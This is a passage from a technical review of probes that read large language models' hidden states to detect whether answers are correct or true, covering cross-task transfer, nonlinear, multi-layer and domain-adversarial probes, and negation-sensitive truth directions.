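Liu and colleagues first trained a logistic regression probe on TruthfulQA only. It reached 82.3% on new TruthfulQA questions but averaged 54.4% on the eight test datasets, where the mean-difference probe averaged 50.7%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63.3% on the same eight datasets.

They infer that the direction carries no information about truth on some of these datasets, but accuracy could also be low because the scores shifted relative to the probe's threshold. On five of the eight, the mean-difference probe scored within half a point of 50%, as it would if it gave nearly every example the same label. The low AUROCs of TruthfulQA probes in *The Confidence Manifold* suggest that probes usually fail to rank true answers above false ones too, although most of the models in that paper were different.

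TruthfulQA is also an unusually poor dataset to train on, since its questions target popular misconceptions. In the Qwen and Llama models that Armstrong and colleagues tested, the TruthfulQA direction was nearly orthogonal to the ARC direction. Part of any improvement over a TruthfulQA probe therefore comes from replacing a poor training set, and a single better dataset might achieve some of it. *No Answer Needed* (2025), which predicts from the question alone whether a model will answer correctly, found that TriviaQA transferred best among its single training sets, though not to GSM8K or the Medals dataset. The paper attributes this to the variety of TriviaQA's questions. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports better transfer from statements about word meanings, which span many topics, than from statements about where cities are. Each comparison involves only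 a handful of datasets, which differ in more than their variety.

The following are average accuracies for LLaMA-2-7B-chat on the eight test datasets, using all 14 training tasks. "Answer probability" labels an answer correct when the model gives it a probability above a threshold.

| Method | Cross-task (%) | Cross-domain (%) | In-domain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression probe | 69.2 | 71.4 | 79.1 |
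| Mean-difference probe | 70.5 | 69.5 | 71.6 |
| Asking the model | 64.8 | 66.1 | 68.7 |
| Answer probability | 60.9 | 62.6 | 67.5 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 77.7 | 76.1 | 85.2 |

The cross-task probes score well above chance and 4 to 6 points above asking the model. This advantage almost disappears in the 13B model, where asking gives 72.7%, logistic regression 72.6% and the mean difference 73.9%. The advantage looks much larger in Mistral-7B, where the mean difference gives 77.1% and the stronger baseline 64.3%. But Mistral-7B is a base model without instruction training, so asking it questions about its answers is a weak test.

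The comparison with answer probability also favors the probes, because in the cross-task setting the probability threshold comes from a different dataset. When Liu and colleagues set the threshold on the test dataset's own training examples, answer probability reached 85.2% on SciQ and 88.5% on CoPA, higher than either cross-task probe. They also changed the example questions in the prompt, so the threshold may not explain the whole improvement. Comparing the methods by AUROC, which doesn't require a threshold, would have avoided the threshold problem.

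Adding training examples from the test dataset raises the logistic regression probe's score by about 10 points, from 69.2% to 79.1%. The gain is only 3 to 6 points on the three question-answering datasets, but 15 on CNN/Daily Mail and 26 on XSum. The mean-difference probe gains just 1 point from these examples.

### More tasks or more examples

Liu and colleagues next added the training tasks step by step. Cross-task accuracy generally rose as the number of tasks grew to 14. They also found that 10 examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. Ten per dataset is only 410 examples in total, so the amount of data can't explain the benefit of adding tasks.

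The method uses more than those 10 labelled examples, though. Head selection uses another 100 validation examples from each dataset, and tuning uses more. *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025) objects that assembling so many datasets is expensive even if each contributes only a few examples.

The toy model from the previous section suggests how much more variety could help. There, every pair of tasks has the same cosine c between their truth directions, and the probe is the sum of the directions from K training tasks. Its cosine with a new task's direction is

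Kc / √(K + K(K − 1)c)

As K grows, this approaches √c. With the same class separation as before, a task-specific probe scores 0.98, and the summed probe has these AUROCs on a new task:

| Cosine between tasks | 1 task | 6 tasks | 14 tasks | 41 tasks | Unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

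Training a probe on more tasks averages out the signal specific to each one, but the probe still can't learn the part of the signal specific to a new task. The gains from adding tasks shrink quickly unless the overlap between tasks is small. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy on unseen tasks rose as they added training tasks. This is still evidence against fully orthogonal truth directions, because accuracy would stay at chance if the directions were orthogonal.

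Some real tasks overlap more than others, so the choice of training tasks also matters. One of the 14 training tasks consists of NQ and TriviaQA questions whose short answers GPT-4 had rewritten as full sentences. The short-answer versions of both datasets are among the eight test sets, so for these two, "cross-task" means little more than a change in answer length.

### Where the false answers came from

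Liu and colleagues needed a false version of every kind of example. For classification and multiple-choice datasets, they filled in a wrong label or option. For NQ, TriviaQA, HotpotQA, SQuAD and both summary datasets, they had GPT-4 write a convincing falsehood. They used GPT-3.5 to do the same for one of the table-to-text datasets.

The correct news summaries are the datasets' own reference summaries, while the false ones come from GPT-4, so a probe can predict the label from writing style without representing truth. That would explain why logistic regression's in-domain accuracy is so high on summaries (90.2% on XSum and 95.9% on CNN/Daily Mail) when asking the model gives only about 67%. *The Confidence Manifold* reports a similar case with HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucinated answers from which Liu and colleagues adapted their instruction for writing false summaries. A probe trained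 on HaluEval reaches an AUROC of 0.99 on that benchmark, while TruthfulQA probes score between 0.18 and 0.47.

Adding CNN/Daily Mail to the fine-tuned model's training data cut its accuracy on XSum from 78.7% to 58.2%. A model that had learned to recognise factual errors in news summaries should not get so much worse after training on more examples.

If style inflates the in-domain scores, it also makes the cross-task probe appear to miss more truth signal than it does. Without the two summary datasets, the gap between in-domain and cross-task scores for logistic regression falls from 9.8 to 6.2 points.

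But GPT-4's style can't explain all of the transfer. GPT-4 wrote the falsehoods in four of the test datasets, while the other four use wrong options. Cross-task logistic regression averages 70.0% on the first group and 68.5% on the second, and the mean-difference probe averages 69.4% and 71.5%. In one training dataset, Liu and colleagues changed the facts in the prompt but not the answer text, which rules out any clue in the wording of the answer.

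A more likely alternative is that the probe detects how plausible the wrong options are. A wrong option often fits the question badly, and the hidden state at the last token may encode that the text is unexpected. Answer probability scores high on SciQ and CoPA, which shows that such a signal exists. The signal would carry over to many tasks, but it would be least useful on false answers to which the model assigns high probability, where a detector is most needed.

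The study can't test answers that a model generates itself, because all its examples are supplied texts. When a model generates an answer, it has already selected text to which it assigns a high probability. A direction found using supplied answers may fail completely on generated ones, as Lee and colleagues found in their small TruthfulQA test.

### Fine-tuning on mixtures of tasks

The best cross-task result in the table comes from fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. Fine-tuning transferred worse than the probes when trained on one task but much better when trained on many. Varied data therefore seem to help even more when training can change the hidden states.

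An earlier experiment, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), had a similar result. Researchers fine-tuned a whole 52-billion-parameter model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. The labels came from 30 sampled answers per question. Training on TriviaQA gave an AUROC of 0.62 on GSM8K's mathematical word problems. Adding arithmetic, Python programming and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) raised it to 0.75, still without any GSM8K examples. The gain may come more from arithmetic, which is related to GSM8K, than from the variety of tasks. Training on the larger mixture also made the model overconfident on GSM8K, where it had been mostly underconfident.

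Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, compared a probe with fine-tuning. They trained on about 20,000 of the models' own answers to questions from 16 datasets, labelled as correct or incorrect, and tested on MMLU. The probe was a small neural network on the last layer, and the fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The probe beat the untrained baselines on multiple-choice questions, but good results on open-ended questions required fine-tuning. Even a model fine-tuned only on multiple-choice questions did better on open-ended ones than a probe trained on open-ended questions.

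Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether the answers mattered. They replaced each answer in the training data with an incorrect option but kept the original label, so only the question could help predict the label. A model fine-tuned on these data performed about as well as the ordinary probe, but clearly worse than one fine-tuned on the real answers. Sentence vectors from separate text-embedding models also matched the probe's performance. A probe trained on 16 datasets may therefore have learned little more than which questions tend to produce errors.

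Transfer may have improved because fine-tuning created a shared truth direction that the original model lacked. But when Liu and colleagues applied the original model's probes to the fine-tuned model's hidden states, cross-task accuracy rose from 69.2% to 75.2% for logistic regression and from 70.5% to 74.5% for the mean difference. This hints that fine-tuning partly strengthened a signal along directions that already existed. Fine-tuning used the same labels as the probes, though, so this signal could include the same artefacts.

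### Newer models

The joint-training experiment in *The Confidence Manifold*, described in the previous section, used newer models but trained on only three datasets at a time. The answers were again supplied. The values are average AUROCs on SciQ, CSQA and FEVER, a dataset of claims to verify.

| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on three datasets, tested on another |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.51 | 0.56 |
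| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |

Qwen2-7B's 0.91 is among the best transfer results for any linear probe. But asking the same model whether the answer is true gives 0.93 to 0.95 on these three datasets, so the transferred probe again adds little beyond asking directly. The average also leaves out HaluEval, where transfer from TruthfulQA was worst. The three GPT-2 models gained at most 0.05, which could be because they are smaller than the others or because they are the only ones without instruction training.

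*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) covers 25 reasoning tasks and uses a different label. Mehrafarin and Konstas took hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning and inserted each one into a run where the model had to answer immediately. The label, which the probe predicts, is whether that run then gives the correct answer. They trained each probe on a single task and tested it on the other 24, and 587 of the 600 pairs of training and test tasks scored above chance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.84 within a task, 0.71 between tasks of the same reasoning type and 0.65 between types. The toy model predicts that joint training helps when overlap is weak but widespread, as it is here, but Mehrafarin and Konstas did not train a joint probe.

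### Why six-task mixtures looked worse

Liu and colleagues sound optimistic and Azizian and colleagues pessimistic, but their experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Liu and colleagues | Azizian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 41 datasets in 14 tasks | 6 datasets |
| Text | supplied answers | the model's own answers |
| Incorrect examples | mostly wrong options and GPT-written falsehoods | the model's own errors, as judged by another model |
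| Probe input | selected attention heads, joined | one hidden state |
| Score | accuracy | AUROC |
| Main comparison | asking the model, answer probability | task-specific probe |

Much of the disagreement comes from the last row, since a probe can beat two simple baselines and still do worse than one trained on the target dataset. Liu and colleagues' own probe does worse by 10 points. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread and the threshold is well placed, accuracies of 70% and 79% correspond to AUROCs of about 0.77 and 0.87, a drop that Azizian and colleagues would call substantial.

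The number of tasks probably explains some of the rest, since accuracy rose as Liu and colleagues added tasks. But the source of the answers may matter more. Kapoor and colleagues used the models' own answers on 16 datasets, and their probe still did poorly on open-ended questions. That probe was nonlinear and read only the last layer, which could also explain the result. A direct test would be to train the same linear probe on 41 datasets twice, once with supplied answers and once with the model's own, and compare both with task-specific probes on the tasks left out.

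## Nonlinear, multi-layer and domain-adversarial probes compared with linear ones

A linear probe does better on unseen tasks when its training data is more varied, but it still does worse than probes trained on the task itself. Some of that gap might come from the probe's design, so researchers have tried small neural networks, probes that read many layers, probes that add something to the model's input, and probes trained to ignore which dataset an example comes from.

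On unseen datasets, nonlinear, multi-layer and domain-adversarial probes mostly beat comparable linear probes by a few hundredths of AUROC, but sometimes the linear probe does better. The evidence is limited because each of the four transfer tests below lacks either a linear probe tested in the same way or a task-specific probe for the same model and dataset.

### When a nonlinear probe could transfer better

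A multilayer perceptron passes the hidden state through one or more layers of nonlinear units. With one such layer, its score is

s(h) = v·ReLU(Wh + a) + b

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Without the ReLU, the formula would reduce to a linear probe. With it, the probe can use one feature differently depending on the value of another.

Suppose a feature x marks correct answers, but with opposite signs in two tasks, and a second feature t marks the task:

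| Task | t | x for correct answers | x for incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Arithmetic | −1 | −1 | 1 |

No weighted sum of x and t beats chance on the two tasks together. A perceptron with two units can compute |x + t|, which is 2 for every correct answer and 0 for every incorrect one. But on a new task where t is 0, |x + t| is 1 for correct and incorrect answers alike, so the perceptron's AUROC falls from 1 to 0.5. It learned a separate rule for each known task, and the gated mixture of 16 networks could do the same.

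A nonlinear probe has an advantage if the shared feature is nonlinear. For example, an activation x might be close to 2 or −2 when the model is confident in its answer and close to 0 when it is guessing. Correct and incorrect answers could then have the same average x in every task, so a linear probe would fail to separate them, while a probe using |x| would work across tasks.

### Perceptrons on three sets of paired texts

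Lee and colleagues looked for nonlinear signals in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using TruthfulQA and two sets of dialogue replies, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial. The probes read the hidden state at the last token of each example, a supplied text labelled factual or hallucinated. Each probe was trained and tested on the same dataset, and the values below are AUROCs averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

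| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean-difference direction alone | 0.834 |
| Mean difference corrected for covariance | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression with a strong weight penalty | 0.952 |
| Perceptron with 256 units | 0.952 |

The perceptron and logistic regression differed by at most 0.002 in all nine combinations. The covariance correction, which is also linear, closed 73% of the gap between the mean difference and logistic regression. On these data, improving on the mean difference seems to require better weights rather than a curved boundary.

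Lee and colleagues go further and describe the signal as dominated by a single mean shift. They point out that logistic regression drops to an AUROC of 0.499 when they remove the mean-difference direction from the hidden states. But this drop follows from how logistic regression works. With all weights at zero and only the offset fitted, the gradient of its loss is

−(n⁺n⁻/N²)(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where n⁺ and n⁻ are the numbers of examples in the two classes. Removing the mean-difference direction makes the two averages equal, so the gradient is zero. The loss has a single minimum, so zero weights are already the best solution and the probe has to perform at chance. This would happen even if the best probe on the original states drew on hundreds of directions. The 0.834 for the mean difference alone is better evidence that one direction carries much of the signal.

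A perceptron trained on the same altered states could have detected a difference in spread between the classes. Lee and colleagues checked the spread by comparing the 20 largest eigenvalues of each class's covariance matrix on TruthfulQA, and found correlations of at least 0.96. This is weak evidence that the spreads are similar, because two lists sorted from largest to smallest usually correlate strongly.

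Training details mattered more than the choice between linear and nonlinear probes. In instruction-tuned versions of the models, a stronger weight penalty raised logistic regression's score at the best layer from 0.935 to 0.957. On the base models, Lee and colleagues' own perceptron averaged 0.033 higher than their version of Azaria and Mitchell's network, which averaged 0.919. A poorly chosen penalty in the linear baseline can easily make a new design appear to beat linear probes.

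The same caution applies to designs that score lower than logistic regression. Lee and colleagues compared it with twelve alternatives, such as probes on the changes between layers or on the model's vocabulary scores. Eleven scored between 0.680 and 0.890 within a dataset, and the twelfth has no such score because it only aligns one dataset with another. One alternative joins the hidden states from three layers and scores 0.870, although logistic regression on the middle layer alone reaches 0.941. Since a probe on the joined states could ignore the other two layers, its lower score must come from overfitting or poor settings. The other alternatives may have similar problems, so their low scores don't rule out the ideas behind them.

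### Equal scores within a dataset do not predict transfer

The tie between the perceptron and logistic regression doesn't show how well either would do on another dataset. Two probes can rank the training dataset's examples equally well using different features, and only some of those features carry over to other datasets.

Lee and colleagues did not report transfer results for the perceptron. For the linear signal, the low cosines between datasets suggest little overlap. The lowest were between HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial (0.075 to 0.098), even though both consist of dialogue. These are absolute values, so they don't show which cosines were negative. A probe with a negative cosine would tend to rank the other dataset's examples backwards.

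Lee and colleagues then adapted probes for Mistral to a new dataset using 500 labelled examples from it. The adapted probes averaged 0.703, compared with 0.931 for probes trained fully on that dataset. They call this a rapid recovery, but a gap of 0.23 remains even with labels from the new dataset. They don't compare the adapted probes with new ones trained on the same 500 examples, so it is unclear whether the original training helped.

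These results also don't show which probe design works best on generated answers, because they come from supplied texts. Lee and colleagues cite work by Liang and Wang (2025) in which perceptrons beat linear probes at detecting token-level errors in freely generated text.

### Penalising features that reveal the dataset

Domain-adversarial training addresses transfer directly. A small network g turns the hidden state into a set of features. One classifier predicts from these features whether the text is correct, and a second predicts which dataset it came from. In the usual form of the method, training solves

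min over g and f, max over d: L_correct(f, g) − λ L_dataset(d, g)

Here f is the correctness classifier, d is the dataset classifier, and each L is the average logistic loss of the corresponding classifier's predictions (the multi-class version if there are more than two datasets). Training adjusts d to lower L_dataset and g to raise it. The weight λ sets how strongly the method penalises features that reveal the dataset. At λ = 0, the method is an ordinary perceptron.

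Domain-adversarial training can remove a shortcut. Suppose the model answers 90% of questions correctly in dataset A and 30% in dataset B, with equally many questions in each. A probe trained on both can reach 80% accuracy by recognising the dataset and predicting "correct" for A and "incorrect" for B, but this doesn't help it rank the answers within a new dataset.

The same difference in accuracy means that the penalty can also apply to real correctness features. In this example, 75% of the correct answers come from A and 87.5% of the incorrect ones come from B, so someone who knows only whether an answer is correct can guess its dataset with 80% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. The penalty would therefore apply even to a feature that marked correctness perfectly and in the same way in both datasets.

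How much this matters depends on λ. The perfect feature lowers the correctness loss by 0.67 and carries 0.21 units of information about the dataset, so an ideal training procedure would discard it entirely only for λ above about 3.3. A smaller λ can still distort a feature, and real training is not ideal. Correctness provides no information about the dataset if every dataset is sampled with the same proportion of correct answers, or if the dataset classifier is trained separately on correct and incorrect answers.

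The penalty also applies to features that mark correctness in only one dataset. If a feature varies with correctness in trivia but stays constant in arithmetic, its values partly reveal the dataset. Removing it lowers the score on trivia but may be worthwhile if the remaining features work on new tasks. If the tasks share no feature that marks correctness, the probe will have little left to use.

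Lee and colleagues included a domain-adversarial probe among their twelve alternatives, with 128 units and λ = 0.1. It averaged 0.795 within datasets, well below logistic regression and even below the mean-difference direction alone. They don't report its score on an unseen dataset, which the method is meant to improve, so we can't tell whether it generalized better. We also can't tell how the adversarial penalty affected the score without training the same network with λ = 0.

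### Reading several layers at once

Combining layers could help if correctness is easiest to read at different depths in different tasks, but the best depth barely varied in Lee and colleagues' data. The best layer in Qwen was layer 18 for all three datasets, and in Llama and Mistral the best layers for different datasets were at most two apart. The mean-difference directions for different datasets still had low cosine similarities, so the choice of layer can't explain much of the mismatch. Averaging five linear probes from neighbouring layers raised the score within a dataset only from 0.952 to 0.954.

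*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe that uses the hidden states from every layer at the answer's last token. It compresses each hidden state to 128 numbers, and a small transformer then processes the layers as if they were a sequence of tokens. The transformer's attention weights depend on the input, so the probe can weight the layers differently for different answers.

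Suresh and colleagues used answers the models generated. They trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another, using 20 pairs drawn from TriviaQA, NQ and three sets of questions about cities, players' birth dates and film casts. The table gives the average change in AUROC relative to four ways of using separate linear probes, as a percentage of the linear probes' score.

| Language model | Last layer | Best layer on training dataset | Most confident layer | Majority vote of all layers |
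|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | +4.9% | +2.1% | +4.9% | +1.7% |
| Alpaca 7B | +0.9% | +1.4% | +1.1% | +1.3% |
| Vicuna 7B | +5.1% | +1.3% | −1.8% | +5.2% |
| Gemma 2B | +6.3% | +3.6% | +1.4% | +3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | +2.4% | −1.6% | −2.2% | +5.9% |

Anyone using a linear probe would normally choose its layer on the training dataset. The average gain over that baseline is 1.4%, smaller than the gain over a linear probe on the last layer. This is a relative change, so it would raise an AUROC of 0.60 by only about 0.008.

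A simpler probe, a linear classifier applied to the joined hidden states of all layers, nearly matched the attention probe in the few cases where Suresh and colleagues give absolute values. Trained on TriviaQA and tested on the city questions in Llama 7B, it scored 0.575, compared with 0.574 for attention. When both were trained on NQ, attention led by at most 0.014 (0.558 to 0.544), which is within the variation between training runs. Reading several layers may help a little, but there is no clear sign in these results that attention is needed.

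Suresh and colleagues don't report results for a probe trained on the city questions, so the gap between the attention probe and a task-specific one is unknown. The attention probe's score on its own training dataset can't replace that comparison, because some datasets are easier than others. In Gemma 2B, it scored 0.763 on TriviaQA, where it was trained, and 0.790 on the city questions. All five datasets also test recall of facts, and Orgad and colleagues had already found that linear probes transfer fairly well among such tasks.

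### Training a probe to lose confidence under perturbation

Luan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, combined three layers with an idea from the theory of stable systems. They propose that a model's hidden states are stable when it knows an answer and unstable near the edge of its knowledge. Their probe V(h, δ) receives hidden states and a number δ, which measures how much the researchers have disturbed them by changing words or adding noise. To the usual logistic loss, they add

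λ · average of max(0, ∂V/∂δ)

which penalises the probe whenever its confidence rises with the disturbance.

Luan and colleagues confirm that the trained probe's confidence falls smoothly as δ grows, and take this as evidence that the probe has captured stability. But the probe receives δ as an input, so it could learn to lower its confidence as δ grows without extracting anything about stability from the hidden states. The penalty would be zero even for a probe that ignored δ.

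They trained the probe on TriviaQA and tested it on CoQA, which has conversational questions, and PopQA, which has questions about entities. They report the area under the precision-recall curve as a percentage. Random scoring would give an area roughly equal to the proportion of positive examples, so these values aren't comparable with AUROCs or across datasets.

| Language model | CoQA, trained on TriviaQA | CoQA, trained on CoQA | PopQA, trained on TriviaQA | PopQA, trained on PopQA |
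|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 71.5 | 76.1 | 54.5 | 63.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.7 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 67.1 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 73.1 | 89.0 | 48.7 | 64.0 |
| Falcon-7B | 47.8 | 66.0 | 39.7 | 61.2 |

The transferred probes beat the average probability of the answer's tokens by 11 to 22 points on CoQA and 25 to 35 on PopQA, so they clearly carry some information from one task to another. In Falcon, they trail task-specific probes by 18 points on CoQA and 21 on PopQA, although Luan and colleagues describe the gap as a modest 5 to 16 points.

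The transfer test did not include a standard probe, so the new design's gain there is unknown. Within datasets, its effect ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 7.6. Removing the stability penalty lowered performance on TriviaQA by 3 to 5 points, but that probe was also trained on TriviaQA. The penalty may work as ordinary regularisation, which could help with new examples from TriviaQA without helping the probe generalise to other datasets.

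### Learning an addition to the prompt

The designs so far leave the hidden states unchanged, so they can only use what the model represents at the chosen tokens. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, instead insert a few learned vectors into the model's input, where the vectors for words normally go. The model processes them along with the question and answer, and a linear probe reads the resulting hidden state. Training adjusts the inserted vectors and the probe together but leaves the model's weights fixed.

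With M inserted vectors of d numbers each, training fits Md + d + 1 parameters. For five vectors in a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, that is 24,577 parameters, about six times as many as a linear probe has. Computation increases by a much larger factor, because every training step has to run the whole language model. For the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, training on GSM8K took about 27 hours.

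Such vectors could lead the model to represent correctness more clearly. On new examples from the training dataset, the method beat a linear probe in eight of nine combinations of Qwen3 model and dataset, by 0.027 to 0.113. The true advantage may be smaller, because Mrykhin and Malykh gave their linear probes a weak penalty on large weights. The same setting lowered the performance of Lee and colleagues' linear probes by about 0.02 to 0.03 on other data.

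In their transfer test on Gemma 3 12B, Mrykhin and Malykh trained on two of the datasets TriviaQA, GSM8K and MedQA (medical exam questions) and tested on the third. They give no task-specific scores for Gemma, so as a rough guide the last column shows their method's scores in Qwen3-8B when trained on the target dataset.

| Dataset left out | Linear probe | Learned prompt vectors | Trained on the dataset itself (Qwen3-8B) |
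|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.549 | 0.625 | 0.856 |
| MedQA | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.734 |
| GSM8K | 0.568 | 0.516 | 0.839 |

The learned vectors raised the average score from 0.543 to 0.556 but lowered the score on GSM8K. They helped most on TriviaQA, but the gap to the task-specific score there is still 0.23. Mrykhin and Malykh acknowledge that robust transfer remains an open problem.

Training on two very different datasets does little to make the method learn anything general. Learned prompt vectors might transfer better with more training tasks, as fine-tuning did, but Mrykhin and Malykh didn't test larger mixtures.

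On TriviaQA, the detectors were also tested on answers from other models. Each detector generally did best on answers from its own model, but the detector built on the largest model, Qwen3-32B, was usually the best one for any given set of answers. This suggests that a detector mostly uses knowledge stored in its own model that is relevant to the question. If so, a probe could work across models without finding a signal specific to the model that wrote the answer.

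### Adding signals from outside the hidden state

A detector can also combine hidden states with other measurements from the same run of the model. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, used hidden states, token probabilities, each layer's contribution to the chosen token, and how attention is spread over the question and answer. They trained 15 small networks, one for each combination of these four signals, then selected a few and combined their outputs.

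The training data came from three datasets of questions that need several facts, and the test data came from PopQA, NQ and TriviaQA, which contain simpler factual questions. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, answered from memory. The table includes two reimplemented probes from earlier work and semantic entropy, which needs no labels and measures how much ten extra answers differ in meaning.

| Method | New questions from the training datasets | PopQA | NQ | TriviaQA |
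|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orgad and colleagues' probe | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.749 | 0.828 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's network | 0.795 | 0.889 | 0.785 | 0.843 |
| Network on hidden states only | 0.834 | 0.917 | 0.795 | 0.859 |
| All four kinds of signal | 0.839 | 0.924 | 0.814 | 0.874 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 | 0.876 | 0.758 | 0.917 |

The probes in the first two rows both score 0.795 on questions like those in training, but Azaria and Mitchell's network scores 0.015 to 0.036 higher on the unseen datasets. Orgad and colleagues' original probe was linear, so this is some evidence that a nonlinear probe can transfer better. However, the original methods also read different tokens, which could explain the difference.

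The full system beats Orgad and colleagues' probe by 0.046 to 0.065 on the unseen datasets. This is the most consistent advantage over a linear probe among these transfer tests. Most of the advantage comes from the network that processes all the hidden states in the question and answer. Adding the other three kinds of signal improves the result by only 0.007 on PopQA, 0.019 on NQ and 0.015 on TriviaQA.

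The small gains in the table are a better measure of what the extra signals add than the comparison of errors that Liu, Tang and Tung rely on. They argue that the signals complement each other because the weaker ones correctly classify a third to a half of the answers that the hidden-state detector gets wrong. Random guessing would also get half of those answers right, and extra signals help only if the system can identify when to use them.

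Some of the information that transfers seems to come from inside the model. Classifiers given only the text came within a few points of the full system on the training datasets but fell much further behind on the hardest unseen ones. Even so, semantic entropy beat the full system on TriviaQA without any training. The main comparison includes no probe trained on PopQA, NQ or TriviaQA, so the gap to a task-specific probe is unknown. The high scores are also for a fairly easy kind of transfer, from harder factual questions to simpler ones.

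DRIFT, a detector by Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), reportedly works across datasets in free generation. Lee and colleagues consider this compatible with the low cosine similarities they found, because a detector might succeed by reweighting several directions even when the mean-difference directions from supplied paired texts are orthogonal. But reweighting can't help if none of the detector's directions is related to correctness on the new task. If DRIFT does transfer without labels from the target dataset, the datasets must share some signal in generated answers that is missing from the paired texts or harder to find there.

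## A two-dimensional truth subspace, tested across layers, instructions and harder tasks

Changing the probe's design did little for transfer, perhaps because few of the new designs addressed a specific, known cause of failure. Researchers understand one failure fairly well. Probes trained on affirmative statements often rank negated statements backwards, because they pick up a second direction in activation space whose sign flips with the word "not". Including enough negated statements in the training data fixes this for simple facts, at least in some layers of some models, but not for statements that require counting.

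### Probes that reverse on negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's neural-network probes for LLaMA 30b, a model with 60 layers. They added a seventh dataset about capital cities and negated statements from two of the original topics, changing "The earth orbits the sun", for example, to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the probes' accuracies on scientific facts at three late layers. Roughly half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would give about 50%.

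| Layer | Affirmative facts | Negated facts, no negations in training | Negated facts, with negated company statements in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned some other property that coincides with truth in the training data. Their candidates include "true and contains no negation" and "true and commonly believed".

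The first candidate, "true and contains no negation", doesn't fit the 37% accuracy on negated statements. A probe for it would label all of those statements false and get about half of them right. An accuracy of 37% means that the probe tended to give true negated statements lower scores than false ones. A probe would do this if it responded to whether the sentence would be true without the "not". It would then give "Paris is not in France" a high score because "Paris is in France" is true.

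The last column is only weak evidence that training on negations doesn't help much. The 550 negated company statements made up only about 3% of the training data. The training data also included the affirmative versions of the test statements, so learning which names belong together would have pushed a probe toward the wrong answers.

### One direction for truth and one that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, gave negated statements equal weight. They used six topics, such as the locations of cities, the symbols of chemical elements and the meanings of Spanish words, with an affirmative and a negated dataset for each. Most of their experiments read layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct at the last token. They approximate the hidden state of statement j in dataset i as

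âᵢⱼ = μᵢ + τᵢⱼ t_G + τᵢⱼ pᵢ t_P

Here μᵢ is the average hidden state of the dataset, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is the polarity-sensitive one. Bürger and colleagues estimate both by least squares.

The product τp is +1 for true affirmative statements and false negated ones, the two cases where the claim without "not" is true. So t_P marks the property that would explain Levinstein and Herrmann's reversed scores.

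For a worked example with two-number hidden states, let μ be (0, 0), t_G be (1, 0) and t_P be (0, 2):

| Statement | τ | p | Hidden state | Score along (1, 2) | Score along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

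A mean-difference probe trained only on the two affirmative statements points along (1, 2). It separates those two by a wide margin but ranks the two negated statements backwards. The direction t_G classifies all four statements correctly.

In general, this probe points along t_G + t_P, while true and false negated statements differ along t_G − t_P. How well the probe separates the negated statements depends on

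(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

If t_G is longer, the probe ranks negated statements correctly. If the two are equally long, it performs at chance, and if t_P is longer, it ranks them backwards. Logistic regression also depends on the noise, so it follows this rule only approximately.

When the training data contain equal numbers of all four types of statement, the least-squares estimate of t_G points in the same direction as the mean difference over all the data, so a standard probe can find this direction without the equation. The improvement comes from balancing the data, and the equation explains why the balance matters.

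The equation also doesn't show whether t_G is a single feature of the model. Like any jointly trained probe, t_G could be the sum of two unrelated features, one for the truth of affirmative statements and one for the truth of negated ones. Finding that the affirmative and negated directions are orthogonal wouldn't settle the question, because t_G + t_P and t_G − t_P are orthogonal whenever t_G and t_P are equally long. Only tests on statements unlike those in training can help decide between these possibilities.

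### How far the general direction transfers

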